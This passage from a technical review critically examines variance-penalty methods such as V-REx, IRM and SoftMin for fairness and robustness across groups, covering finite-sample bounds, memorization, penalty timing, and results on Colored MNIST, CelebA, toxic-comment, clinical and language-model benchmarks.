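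Xie and colleagues tried the rule on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three of the four types of image at a time and measured accuracy on the type where the model did worst. This accuracy averaged 86.2% for ERM and 87.0% for RVP with the recommended λ of 1.13. A λ of 10 also gave 87.0%, so the experiment gives little support to the rule in particular. They reported the best accuracy reached at any point in training, and choosing that point requires looking at the test results.

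RVP also makes the sampling problem harder to correct. The half-batch estimate can be negative and so have no real square root. Even when it is positive, the square root of an unbiased variance estimate is not generally an unbiased estimate of the standard deviation.

### Finite-sample guarantees

*ProME* (2026) trains models on groups that it infers from the data. It relies on the earlier bound that no group's risk can exceed the average by more than √((m − 1)V). If the inferred groups don't match the real ones, the bound for the real groups has an extra term for the mismatch. But the bound applies to fixed risks and doesn't account for sampling error.

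For losses between 0 and 1, we can add the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from its expectation. Let n be the size of the smallest group's sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every sample risk is within

t = √(ln(2m/δ)/(2n))

of the true risk. If no risk moves by more than t, the standard deviation of the risks can't change by more than t either. The plug-in standard deviation is therefore within t of the true √V, and the worst-group risk is at most r̄ + √(m − 1) times the plug-in standard deviation, plus t.

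With ten groups of 50 people and 95% confidence, t is 0.24, which is too large to be useful. With 5,000 people per group, it is 0.024. These figures are for one fixed model. If training chooses among a million models, we replace m in the formula with 10 million, and t rises to 0.045 at 5,000 per group.

Xie and colleagues give a finite-sample theorem linking RVP to extrapolation. Under certain conditions, the RVP objective equals the largest weighted sum of the sample risks, where each weight must be at least a fixed minimum and the weights together must stay within a limited distance of equal weights. The conditions are demanding. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the true standard deviation between environments is 0.05, the theorem requires more than 6,400 examples per environment. Its probability guarantee reaches 95% only with more than 9,500 environments.

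*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a version of IRM that chooses the lowest-risk model among those whose squared-gradient penalty is at most ε. In general, the sample must be large enough to show which models are within this limit, so the required sample size grows as some model's penalty gets closer to ε.

Under covariate shift, if the candidate models include the correct one, ERM and IRM both find it given unlimited data. With many candidate models, the two methods also need similar amounts of data, so neither has a clear advantage.

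The methods differ when some inputs are effects of the outcome or share a hidden cause with it. ERM then relies on those inputs however much data it has. For linear models and squared error, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM gets within √ε of the ideal coefficients, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples exceeds

(16L⁴/ε²) × ln(2H/δ)

In this formula, H is the number of candidate models and L is the largest possible gradient of the loss on one example. If L is 2 and there are 1,000 candidates, about 27 million examples are enough to get within 0.1 of the ideal coefficients with 95% probability, though far fewer may be enough in practice. An earlier version of the proof had an error, but correcting it did not change the main findings.

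The theorem also requires sufficiently diverse environments. If the outcome is a polynomial of degree p in its causes, the number of environments must grow like the number of inputs raised to the power p. A quadratic relation with 20 inputs would need on the order of 400 environments.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the theory on versions of Colored MNIST with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. ERM and IRM did about equally well when only the mix of inputs changed. In three versions where the relation between colour and label changed, ERM did badly in the new environment at every sample size. IRM did better, but when a hidden cause linked colour and label, its error rate was 45%, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for guessing.

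### When the network memorizes its training data

All the corrections for sampling noise assume that the model doesn't depend on the sample. A large neural network can break this assumption by memorizing the training data. Every training loss, and therefore every r_e, is then close to zero, and the plug-in variance almost vanishes. Each group's weight in training approaches 1/m, as in ERM, even though the groups' risks on new people may still be very unequal.

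The IRMv1 penalty vanishes as well. With squared error, the gradient for one example is 2f(f − Y), where f is the prediction and Y is the outcome, so it is zero when the two are equal. Half-batches don't help, because the network has memorized both halves. We could compute the variance on people the model has never seen, but training on that variance would make them part of the training data.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* demonstrates this on Colored MNIST. When a network was trained by ERM, with neither penalty in its objective, both penalties eventually fell close to zero, even though ERM relies on colour in this task.

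Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger result in *Malign Overfitting*. Even in a very simple setting, any learning rule that fits the training data perfectly, by any margin, however small, fails to satisfy the kinds of invariance that such penalties are meant to produce. They also give an algorithm that avoids a perfect fit and learns an invariant classifier in the same setting. So a better estimate of V may not be enough if the network still fits every training example.

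### When to apply the penalty

The penalty therefore has to take effect before memorization, but not too early. In the Colored MNIST experiments of Krueger and colleagues, a strong penalty at the start pushed the network towards a constant prediction and kept it from learning. V-REx did not impede the use of a stable feature in the earlier one-feature analysis, but a real network first has to discover shape, and until it does, ignoring the image is probably the easiest way to equalize the risks.

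Suddenly increasing the penalty's weight after about 100 passes through the data gave the best results. By then, the network had learned useful features but had not yet started to memorize. Within a few passes, its accuracy had reached 85%, the most that colour allows, in the training environments and had fallen to 15% in the test environment. Its accuracy on grey digits kept improving after that, so it was still learning about shape while it relied on colour for its predictions.

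Krueger and colleagues suggest increasing the penalty when accuracy on the training data starts to exceed accuracy on held-out data from the same environments. This rule needs no data from the test environment. In their experiments, test accuracy was highest when they increased the penalty at about that point. But they came up with the rule by looking at these same Colored MNIST runs, and they say it still needs testing on another task.

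## What the experiments show

Most researchers who have tested V-REx measured accuracy on new data, not the gap in risk between groups. Few tests have used demographic groups, and several of those cover IRM or group DRO but not V-REx.

### Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, the model must decide whether a digit is 0–4 or 5–9. A model that uses only shape can be at most 75% accurate. Colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images, so a model that relies on colour does very badly on the test.

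*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports these accuracies:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

V-REx and IRM differ by 1.8 points in the test, less than the reported variation of ±2.5 for IRM. Both used settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen using the test environment. The experiment shows that the penalties can make a network largely ignore colour, but not whether anyone would find the right settings without seeing the test data.

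The table has no gap between the two training environments, but we can estimate one. Images with the same label and colour are alike in every environment, so a fixed model's accuracy on new images changes in a straight line as the share of matching colours changes. Between training, where the share averages 85%, and the test, where it is 10%, ERM loses 70 points. The two training environments are only ten percentage points apart, so ERM's accuracy should differ between them by about 9 points. For V-REx, the same calculation gives 0.4 points. (These are rough figures because memorization inflates training accuracy.)

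If the two training environments were fixed groups of people, V-REx would almost remove the gap between them but leave both worse off. Colour alone gives the right answer for 80% of one group and 90% of the other, while shape alone can't exceed 75% in either. Only the possibility of the link between colour and label reversing justifies this levelling down.

The paper also plots the risk of several models against the strength of the link between colour and label. As the penalty weight β rises, the lines flatten. Someone who chose β by the worst-group risk in training would choose 50, although larger values gave better results when the link was reversed.

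### Three versions with covariate shift

In the original task, the main difference between environments is how well colour predicts the label. Krueger and colleagues made three variants in which the mix of images also differs between the training environments. The first varies the share of digits from 0 to 4. The second removes 0 and 5 and varies the share of 1, 2, 6 and 7. The third has two versions of each colour and varies how often each version appears. A number p between 0 and 0.5 controls the imbalance, which is most extreme at p = 0.

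V-REx had higher test accuracy than IRM in all three versions, averaged over three runs. To check whether bad settings explained IRM's lower accuracy, Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations of settings for each value of p and counted how many did better than guessing. At small values of p, no IRM settings did. V-REx beat guessing with 4.4% of settings when the classes were unbalanced (p = 0.1), 23.7% when the digits were unbalanced (p = 0.1) and 2.0% when the colours were unbalanced (p = 0.2).

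This supports the theory that equal risk also protects against some kinds of covariate shift, which IRM does not account for. But 2.0% of 340 is about seven settings, and a developer without the test environment would have had little chance of choosing one of them.

### Control tasks and DomainBed

Krueger and colleagues ran a more realistic test of tuning on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robotics tasks. They added misleading features to what the robot observes. They chose the settings on one task, swinging up a pole on a cart, then used them on two others, a walking robot and a finger that spins an object. Over ten runs, V-REx earned more reward than ERM and IRM. This is somewhat surprising, because how predictable the outcome is also varies in these tasks, and V-REx failed under such variation in the linear-model simulations. The experiment measured reward and had no groups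 to compare.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz created DomainBed, a collection of image datasets with common rules for tuning. Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on the four datasets that need the least computation and chose its settings using held-out data from the training environments. They took the figures for ERM and IRM from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

| | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
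| VLCS (photographs) | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| Average | 70.7% | 70.2% | 70.6% |

The three methods are about equally accurate in DomainBed, even on Colored MNIST. The Colored MNIST accuracies are not comparable with the earlier ones, because DomainBed tests on each environment in turn and averages the results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already found that most of the gains on Colored MNIST vanish when developers can't use the test environment to choose a model. DomainBed measures only accuracy, so V-REx might have narrowed the gaps between environments without changing the average.

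### Worst-group accuracy in later benchmarks

Later results are not much more favourable than these early ones. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) compares the methods on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and on a harder version called CelebA+. It reports accuracy in the worst group, which is closer to a fairness measure, and also tests the methods when some labels are wrong.

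| | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, no added noise | 88.1% | 86.9% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| CelebA, noise 0.1 | 63.1% | 61.7% | 59.3% | 60.2% |
| CelebA, noise 0.25 | 50.2% | 51.2% | 49.0% | 49.5% |
| CelebA+, no added noise | 71.7% | 75.4% | 71.9% | 73.9% |
| CelebA+, noise 0.1 | 65.4% | 62.4% | 61.7% | 69.9% |
| CelebA+, noise 0.25 | 55.0% | 53.0% | 57.0% | 50.0% |

V-REx is best in two rows and worst in one. On CelebA without added noise, ERM and V-REx both have an average accuracy of 93.5%, and their worst-group accuracy is 5.4 and 4.2 points below that, respectively. This 1.2-point improvement is no larger than the reported variation in ERM's worst-group accuracy.

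*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reproduces figures from an earlier benchmark in which IRM left much larger gaps. The gap between its average and worst-group accuracy was 14 points on Waterbirds, the bird pictures described earlier, and 22 points on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. On CheXpert, which contains chest X-rays, IRM averaged 89.8% accuracy but reached only 34.4% on its worst group, even though it had used group labels in training.

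IRM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 63.0% in these figures and 86.9% in the table above. This 24-point gap is far larger than any difference between methods in the table, so I would not compare a V-REx result from one paper with an IRM result from another.

### IRM and toxic comments

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, tested whether IRM makes a classifier of toxic comments fairer. They used about 450,000 comments from news sites. People had rated whether each comment was toxic and which demographic groups it was about. In this dataset, 28% of comments about Black people are toxic, compared with 11% overall, so a model might learn to treat any mention of a group as a sign of toxicity.

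They exaggerated this link in the training environments and reversed it in the test environment, as in Colored MNIST. Whether a comment mentions the group matches whether it is toxic in 80% or 90% of training comments, but in 10% of test comments. In each environment, half the comments are toxic and half are about the group. The classifier was a logistic regression on numerical summaries of the text. They measured fairness in the test environment by two gaps between comments about the group and other comments. The equalized-odds gap is the average of the differences in false positive and false negative rates, and the demographic-parity gap is the difference in the share of comments that the model classifies as toxic.

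| Comments about | Accuracy, ERM | Accuracy, IRM | Equalized-odds gap, ERM | Equalized-odds gap, IRM | Parity gap, ERM | Parity gap, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 | 29.8 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| Muslims | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 | 32.5 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 | 23.6 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Mental illness or learning disability | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 | 25.0 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

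IRM narrowed the equalized-odds gap by 15 to 20 points for three of the four groups and was also more accurate for them. On data like the training data, it was 3 to 6 points less accurate than ERM. When Adragna and colleagues gave the models direct information on whether a comment was about the group, ERM's test accuracy fell by about 12 points on average and IRM's by about 3, which suggests that IRM had learned to rely less on group mentions.

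The improvement is real, but the researchers used the test environment to choose the settings, and they estimate that a model that ignored group mentions completely could have reached 80%. IRM probably relied on the length of the comment instead. When the researchers represented each comment by the average of its word vectors, which hides its length, IRM did no better than guessing, even in the training environments. With the sum of the word vectors, which reveals length, it reached 80% in training and 62% in the test. Length doesn't make a comment toxic, and a model that relies on it would probably fail on a site that limits comment length.

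We also can't learn much about equal risk from this design, because the environments are collections of comments, not demographic groups. The IRM penalty therefore never directly compares comments about Black people with other comments. As in the earlier lending example, a model with equal error rates could still have a large equalized-odds gap.

*FEED* (2024) reports less encouraging results for IRM on seven unseen domains. In one, IRM's accuracy was 68%, compared with 93% for ERM, and its demographic-parity gap was twice as large. In another, IRM had a smaller equalized-odds gap than ERM (0.047 against 0.064), but its accuracy was only 59%, compared with 87%.

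In their work on partial invariance, Choraria and colleagues use V to measure the fairness of IRM. They simulate 24 environments in which a threshold on a single number must separate two classes, and each environment is a shifted copy of the previous one. When the shifts are small, IRM with one shared threshold gives a low V but a higher error rate. A threshold beyond all the data would make V zero, but the error rate would be 50% in every environment.

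### Tests on patients

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of V-REx on demographic groups that I know of. It compares eight methods on intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. The methods include ERM, IRM, group DRO, V-REx and its standard-deviation version, RVP.

On the X-rays, no method was consistently more accurate than ERM at a new site. The intensive-care records were also tested with artificial shifts. In one, each record was given a misleading clue: a copy of the correct label, altered so that it was wrong in, for example, 20%, 30% and 40% of cases in the three training environments and in 90% of cases in the test. Some methods did slightly better than ERM in such tests, but only when the misleading link between the clue and the label was strong.

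The fairness test used patients selected so that the outcome was more common in one gender than the other. None of the methods produced a fairer model than ERM without losing overall performance. The environments were regions or hospitals, so the V-REx penalty compared risk across sites, not between men and women. The result is therefore evidence only against V-REx reducing gender gaps as a side effect.

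Other clinical studies do compare demographic groups directly, but with different methods. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tests several forms of distributionally robust optimization on groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. With few exceptions, ERM on pooled data was best overall and for every group, including the worst-off. When patients were grouped by age, some of the robust methods raised the loss in predicting in-hospital deaths, especially for younger patients.

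Penalties on other fairness criteria show the same pattern. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) found that raising the weight on equalized odds or equal opportunity steadily worsened performance for every group, with few exceptions. These penalties differ from V, but the result suggests that levelling down is common in clinical data and not just in constructed examples. One possible reason is that a flexible model can already serve all the groups about as well as the records allow, so a penalty can do little to improve one group at another's expense.

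*MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for fairness in medical imaging, compares eleven methods on new datasets. It doesn't include V-REx or IRM, but it reports the loss in each group, so we can calculate V. In one test with five groups, ERM had an average loss of 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.03 across groups, and group DRO had an average loss of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Group DRO's losses were slightly lower on average and slightly less equal across groups, but both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

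### Phones, hospitals and other clients

Variance penalties are more common in federated learning, where fairness usually means similar performance for each client. *FAIRVAR* (2025) compares penalties on the variance of the clients' losses with penalties on the variance of their gradients on image classification tasks. When there were many clients with different kinds of data and the images were complex, the penalties improved both fairness and overall performance. Penalizing the variance of the gradients gave the most consistent results.

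This is evidence that a variance penalty needn't level down, but the result may not carry over to demographic groups, since one client may hold data on several groups. Malekmohammadi and Yu are less optimistic about earlier methods in this field, warning that concentrating on clients with high losses usually holds back those that are doing well and can reduce average accuracy.

A comparison of V-REx, IRM and ERM that treats demographic groups as the environments and reports the risk in each is still hard to find. The VFair experiments described earlier come closer to this, since Wang and colleagues measured the gaps between demographic groups. Training with VFair takes about twice as long as with ERM. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) uses the variance of group losses as one of the fairness measures in its experiments.

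### Finding concepts inside language models

The most recent comparison of the penalties is by Karlekar and colleagues, who developed CARE, a method for finding concept directions in language models. A direction is useful if a simple linear classifier can use it to detect a concept, such as a harmful request. Karlekar and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers with the V-REx and IRM penalties and with group DRO.

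In two of their three tasks, the environment matches the label in 95% of the training examples. For example, most harmful requests use role-play or a similar disguise and most harmless ones are direct. In the hardest test, this link is reversed. These are the average accuracies over seven combinations of task, model and layer:

| Method | Link as in training | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 94% | 26% |
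| IRM | 93% | 26% |
| Group DRO | 93% | 25% |
| V-REx | 94% | 29% |
| CARE, shared direction | 96% | 70% |

V-REx gains almost nothing, as we should expect with this design. A classifier that only recognizes the environment is wrong in 5% of cases in both environments, so its risks are equal and V is zero. It can also satisfy the IRM constraint, because its two scores never occur in the same environment.

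CARE gives each environment its own direction in addition to a shared one, so the shared direction doesn't have to capture everything that predicts the label. Adding the V-REx penalty to the shared direction raised its average accuracy from 84.5% to about 88% and helped in eight of ten settings. Penalizing the gap between the worst risk and the average, which MM-REx also penalizes, raised it to between 89% and 90% and helped in all ten. The IRM penalty lowered average accuracy to 71%. These averages seem to come from validation data with the same link as in training, so they don't show how much the penalties help when the link changes. The penalties also didn't reliably make the directions better for changing the model's behaviour.

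The remaining task is about toxic statements, and its environments are the demographic groups that the statements target. In the training data, 65% of the statements target LGBTQ people, and 5% target each of seven other groups. The table gives the accuracy on test statements with the same mix, then the average accuracy when 65% target one of the other groups instead.

| Model | Logistic regression | V-REx | IRM | Group DRO |
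|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 9 | 65.6%, 61.0% | 61.3%, 58.5% | 57.0%, 55.2% | 58.4%, 55.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 64.8%, 61.1% | 59.7%, 57.7% | 58.2%, 55.1% | 58.7%, 56.4% |
| Ministral 3B | 78.4%, 72.6% | 80.5%, 75.6% | 79.6%, 74.6% | 80.3%, 75.1% |

Karlekar and colleagues measured accuracy, not group gaps, but the drop from the first figure to the second roughly indicates the largest group's advantage. V-REx shrinks this drop in every row. It lowers both accuracies in GPT-2 and raises both in Ministral, a newer and larger model, so the same penalty seems to level down in one model and help everyone in the other. However, the training set had only 356 statements, with about 18 for each of the smaller groups, which is far too few to estimate a group's risk accurately.

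### Penalizing variance across rewards

In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) apply a variance penalty to several rewards for the same answer rather than to groups of people, but the mathematics is nearly the same. They train language models to answer medical questions, and another model checks each answer against 5 to 17 criteria. If training averages the rewards, an answer can make up for failing one criterion by doing very well on others.

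They first put the rewards on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. One version of their method then maximizes the average reward minus β times the variance. The main version, SoftMin, replaces this with

−(1/k) ln((1/M) Σ e^(−kZ_j))

where Z_j is the scaled reward for criterion j and M is the number of criteria. At small k, this is close to the average minus k/2 times the variance. As k grows, it approaches the lowest reward. The table gives scores on HealthBench, a test with 5,000 health questions, averaged over five training runs. The first figure is the best score during training and the second is the score at the end.

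| Model size (parameters) | Average reward | Average minus variance (β = 1) | SoftMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.172, 0.023 | 0.180, 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.215, 0.160 | 0.214, 0.152 |
| 14 billion | 0.207, 0.042 | 0.222, 0.153 | 0.254, 0.217 |

The plain variance penalty helped the two larger models and harmed the smallest. Montero and colleagues had chosen β using the 7-billion-parameter model, where the penalty worked best. In that model, performance rose and fell as β increased. Some of this may be chance, because they trained only once at each value and final scores vary a lot between runs. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a slightly larger β will make risk slightly more equal across groups with slightly higher average risk.

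With β = 1, the plain variance penalty gives a negative weight to any reward more than 0.5 above the average for that answer, so doing worse on that criterion counts as an improvement. Negative weights were probably common, since the rewards for an answer typically had a standard deviation of about 0.6 when training used the plain average. SoftMin avoids this defect because its weights are proportional to e^(−kZ_j) and therefore always positive.

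The same formula would work for groups. Minimizing (1/k) ln((1/m) Σ e^(kR_e)) is close to V-REx with β = k/2 when the gaps in risk are small, but making a group worse off never lowers the objective. As k grows, the objective approaches the worst-group risk, so minimizing it, like group DRO, can leave the groups with unequal risks.

Noise remains a problem for SoftMin, though a smaller one than for training on the lowest reward alone. Montero and colleagues randomly corrupted the scores for one criterion, with a noise level of 0.5. Training on the lowest reward gave this criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, compared with 1.2 times for SoftMin. Neither method can distinguish a low score caused by an unreliable judge from one caused by a bad answer, just as V-REx can't distinguish a noisy group from a badly served one.
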